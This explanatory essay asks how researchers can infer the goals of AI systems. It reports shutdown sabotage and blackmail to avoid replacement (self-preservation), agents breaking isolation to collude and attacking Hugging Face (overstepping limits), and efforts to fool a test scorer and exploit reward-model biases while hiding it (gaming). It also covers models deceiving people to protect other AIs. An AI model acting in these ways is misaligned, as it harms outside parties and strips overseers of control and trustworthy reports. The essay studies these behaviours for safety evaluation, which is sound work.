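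A chatbot that praises an upset user's plan might want to comfort her, or it might want only to help and believe that upset people benefit from praise. We can distinguish these explanations by changing the belief, as experimenters do with rats. If the user says that a bank will reject her plan unless she finds every mistake, a chatbot that wants to help should point out the mistakes, while one that wants to comfort her may keep praising the plan.

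We can predict a chatbot's reply by assuming that it wants to help, even if we don't already know which reply is likely. Some would say that it only wants to produce likely text. This fits whatever the chatbot writes, but we can use it to predict a reply only if we already know which reply is likely.

We also need to decide what has the desires. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to "quasi-agents", whose quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires we can attribute from behaviour without claiming that they are real beliefs and desires. He identifies these quasi-agents with threads of conversation rather than the underlying model. If he is right, a researcher who asks each question in a fresh conversation is sampling thousands of short-lived agents. We can use their average answer to predict how a new conversation will probably begin, but it may not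 predict the choices of an agent that has already defended one choice at length.

### Choices with consequences

Researchers often call a model's choice in a detailed scenario its "revealed" preference. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for instance, compares models' general attitudes to risk with their choices in situations such as selecting a treatment programme. These comparisons show whether a model applies its stated principles to specific cases, but the model is only answering questions, and its answers don't affect what happens next.

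In an agentic task, a model's choices affect what it can do later. In 2025 Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared the preferences that models stated with where they went in a virtual environment. The two often agreed, though how closely varied by model and condition. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a small disagreement between statement and action in the tower task, where it wrote that it should take more measurements and then took none.

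*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* then uses its fitted utilities in behavioural experiments. If a model really wants an outcome, it should make some effort to bring it about. Although these utilities had predicted the models' answers well, there was a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. For now, a good fit to a model's stated choices is weak evidence about what it will work for.

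Such a gap doesn't prove that the models lack desires. A model may want to help a charity but doubt that its test performance will send the charity money. It may also already be working as hard as it can, in which case no incentive could improve its performance.

Everitt and colleagues' method could help with the second problem, because it identifies tasks in which a model doesn't use its full ability. We could take a model that measures each block only once and tell it, in some runs, that a higher tower will bring about an outcome it ranks near the top. In other runs, we would name an outcome it ranks near the bottom. If the model believes us and its preference affects its actions, it should take more measurements for the outcome it ranks higher.

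## Explaining why an AI system did what it did

Suppose a delivery robot keeps driving after someone presses its stop button. It might have wanted to deliver its parcel, wanted to stay switched on, or believed that the button was only for emergencies. In each case we can say that it was pursuing a goal, and this broad description is enough to justify taking the robot out of service. But to work out how to fix it, or whether it would have stopped if it had been empty, we need a more specific motive. We can look for one as psychologists do with rats, by finding a situation in which the possible motives lead to different behaviour. For example, we could press the button when the robot has no parcel.

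### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes resisted, and some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

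A model might resist shutdown because it wants to survive, or because it has two conflicting instructions and misjudges which has priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, also from 2025. In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command to get each problem and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a message that running the command again would shut the machine down, so a model that ran it could never submit its answers.

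They ran each version of the test 1,000 times and counted the model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately.

| Version of the test | What we should expect if the model wants to survive | What we should expect if it misjudges priorities | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | Resistance | Resistance | 7% |
| A warning in advance that it must allow a shutdown | Some resistance | Less resistance | 84% |
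| A statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | Some resistance | Compliance | 100% |
| The same statement, and news that the model will be wiped and replaced | More resistance | Compliance | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | Resistance | Compliance | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

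These results count against a strong desire to survive, but they don't exclude a weak one, because a model could want to survive but want to follow clear instructions more. They also don't exclude rare resistance, since a model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of complying 1,000 times in a row. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept both points, and conclude that the original test is too sensitive to its wording to provide much evidence about self-preservation.

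The 7% also overstates the original behaviour because it includes runs in which a model tried to submit its answers early or save its work, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. In a third of the non-compliant runs, Gemini's written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, the strongest version told models to put allowing the shutdown above any other instruction. This reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own test, it worked less well than theirs, though a person would probably take the two to mean the same thing.

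Palisade also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Neither explanation fits this finding. Standing instructions usually have more authority, so putting the instruction there should have made its priority clearer, and a desire to survive shouldn't depend on where the instruction appears.

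The model may also understand its instructions but prioritize finishing the task over following them. The advance warning was not very ambiguous. A pupil told to hand over her exam paper on request, finished or not, knows that she shouldn't hide it. We could separate confusion from disobedience by asking the model beforehand what it should do if the shutdown message appears. If it answers correctly and then resists shutdown, it didn't misunderstand the instructions.

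Some readers of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its work is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, since staying switched on helps with almost any task. A defender of the post distinguished this behavior from a general tendency, produced by training, for a model to preserve itself whenever it can. Only the general tendency predicts that a model will resist shutdown after its task is over, and the models showed no such resistance. But the distinction would matter less for an agent whose task lasted for months, because it would nearly always be in the middle of its work when someone wanted to switch it off.

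### Later tests of shutdown

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports a one-week replication in which o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs before any change to the instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may resist in some situations, but suggests that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether such results support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when resisting would lead to catastrophe.

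Unclear priorities explain the results of some other tests less convincingly. In an Anthropic experiment, models learned from a fictional company's emails that they were going to be replaced, and some blackmailed an employee to prevent it. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* notes that the threat of replacement was sometimes enough by itself, and that explicit warnings did not stop the behaviour.

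The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, describes a study from two Californian universities in which models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro deceived people to prevent the shutdown of *other* AI systems, without being told to. A desire for their own survival wouldn't explain this. The models might care about other AI systems, or they might be reluctant to let anything useful be destroyed. We could tell these explanations apart by replacing the other AI system with an ordinary database that somebody wants to delete. A model that cares specifically about AI systems should allow the deletion.

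### A goal that researchers installed

Nobody knows for certain why the models resisted shutdown, so we can't check an explanation against the right answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created a case in which they could check. They first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists some of these biases, such as giving recipes higher ratings if they include chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate, and penalising a certain feature of code in the programming language Kotlin.

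Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit most of these biases, but left some out. Finally, they trained it to hide what it was doing.

We could describe the result as a collection of separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. That description gives us no reason to expect the model to exploit the biases left out of its training, because it never practised exploiting them. We could instead say that the model wants high scores from reward models and believes what it has read about them. We would then expect it to exploit the remaining biases too, and it did. We need both the goal and the belief to make this prediction.

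A third description fits equally well. The model may have learned to do whatever the documents said reward models score highly, without caring about its own score. We could test this by convincing the model that a new reward model gives low scores to answers with chocolate. If the model wants a high score, it should leave the chocolate out, like a rat that stops pressing a lever for food it no longer likes. If it is only following the documents, it should keep adding chocolate.

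Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded. Those three used unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into many components that often correspond to recognisable topics. The fourth team failed. It could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its weights or training data. An auditor might take chocolate in a soup recipe for a random mistake, but can see what the model's strange choices have in common after also finding documents about what reward models score highly.

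*Diff Mining* later looked for the same objective by comparing the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after extra training. The words that stood out included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI". The last pointed to the common theme, since every bias concerned AI reward models. An auditor can use such a list to decide what to investigate, but she would still have to test the model's behaviour to learn whether it is trying to satisfy reward models or to avoid their biases.

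The experiment was easier than most real audits would be. The teams knew there might be something to find, and the training documents described the model's beliefs in plain words. If a model acquired a goal through trial and error, there might be no such documents to search.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines motives in a real incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

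METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, which would be the obvious explanation.

Much of the evidence comes from what the agents already had. Within hours of first communicating, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal it. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that got its flag the wrong way. Many were also confident that their tasks couldn't be solved as intended, which would mean there was no proper solution to steal. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, so these agents were often right. Before the attack, the agents had worked together mostly on finding ways to fool the scorer.

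METR also had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack in its busiest hour. Most of the agents gave several.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To explore whatever was there | 44 |
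| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. METR did not check these motive labels in detail, and warns that the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want records of other attempts to learn how the scorer had judged them. If a quarter of the agents in the larger group belonged in the smaller one, the groups would be the same size.

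The model that did the labelling, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR noticed no cases of the model lying in its analysis, but could not rule this out.

One leading agent's behaviour gives some independent support. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in its test, and sent other agents to check. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had reason to continue. However, this agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

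The agents also seem to have wanted both to pass their own tasks and to help one another, though we can't tell from METR's examples how much they wanted each. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer that only other agents could use. An agent that cared only about its own score should not have done this unless it had little to lose. One agent that agreed to end its run early had reasoned that its chances of passing might already be close to zero. Another cancelled a similar experiment because the risk to its own task was too great.

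The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer checked how they had obtained their flags. We could test METR's main conclusion by running the agents again and convincing them at the start that the scorer does not check this. If they had attacked Hugging Face to learn how to satisfy the scorer, they should now submit their flags and stop, but if they wanted access to other companies' systems for its own sake, they should attack anyway. METR could not try this on the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

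The right fix for OpenAI would depend on why the agents attacked. If impossible tasks and a false belief about the scorer caused the attack, repairing the test would remove much of the reason for it. If training had taught the agents to cheat whenever they were stuck, we should expect similar behaviour on other difficult tasks. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks root cause investigations should examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

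In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks and found that communicating and hiding information helped. This explanation may be true, but it is too broad to predict which remedy would work.

### The objection to mental language

Some researchers think that descriptions like "the agents wanted to fool the scorer" go too far. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically recorded the signing of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that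 the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs asking over and over for an orange. He may have learned only that more signing brought food sooner.

Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of scheming make similar mistakes, such as relying on striking anecdotes and leaving out control conditions. In one study, models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which looks like cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as "hacking" because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it may just have played badly.

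They also argue that a frightening story can make an ordinary result look alarming. Suppose we tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If it sometimes recommends the first and sometimes the second, nobody worries. A model that is told both to finish its maths problems and to let itself be shut down faces a similar conflict, but researchers describe its wavering as resistance to shutdown. A useful control would be to test whether models ignore the second instruction as often with desserts as with shutdowns. If they do, we have no reason to think they care about shutdown in particular.

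Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of mental language is partly about prediction. One study found that models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and concluded that models often know when they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a network can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. If a model knows when it is being tested, we would expect it to behave differently during tests, but its ability to sort transcripts doesn't show that it will.

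They make a similar point about motives by comparing a language model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly doesn't necessarily want to hurt anybody, and we can't predict from the performance how she will behave at home. In the blackmail experiment, the researchers put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways for it to achieve its goal. The results show that a model can produce blackmail, but we can infer little from them about how often it would do so in ordinary use.

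The danger may depend on what a system does, whatever its motive. An AI agent that is playing a part may still have access to real computers. Hugging Face had to shut the agents out whether they wanted to understand a scorer, steal answers or act like hackers in a story. Wavering between two instructions is harmless when the choice is between desserts, but it could be disastrous when one of the instructions is to shut down.

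This reply is right about past incidents and about any situation in which every plausible motive leads to the same behaviour. We still need control conditions to find out how often a system behaves dangerously and what sets it off. We also need some account of the cause to predict what the system will do in untested circumstances. That account doesn't have to describe the system's feelings or experiences. For example, "The agents acted to satisfy the scorer" is useful if it correctly predicts that they will stop when they no longer have to satisfy it.

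Good behaviour can be misleading too. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with goals its developers don't want might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves its goals. Evidence from inside the system could help in such cases if researchers have shown that the internal states they measure guide its actions.

How much evidence evaluators need therefore depends on the decision they have to make.

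| Claim | Evidence it needs | Safety decision it can support |
|---|---|---|
| **It did X.** | A reliable record of what the system did, what instructions and tools it had, and whether anyone prompted the behaviour | Stop the system, repair the damage, warn those affected and begin an investigation |
| **It reliably brings about X.** | Many runs under varied conditions, with controls, a count of how often X happens, and a check that failures aren't due to lack of ability | Permit, restrict or forbid its use in conditions like those tested |
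| **It has goal G.** | Tests in new situations where G and rival goals predict different behaviour, including tests that change what the system believes | Choose a remedy aimed at G, and decide which untested situations need extra safeguards |
| **It represents G and plans for it.** | Internal states from which researchers can read G and the plan, and experiments in which changing those states changes the behaviour as predicted | Use those states to watch for dangerous plans before the system acts, and to check whether good behaviour in tests is a pretence |
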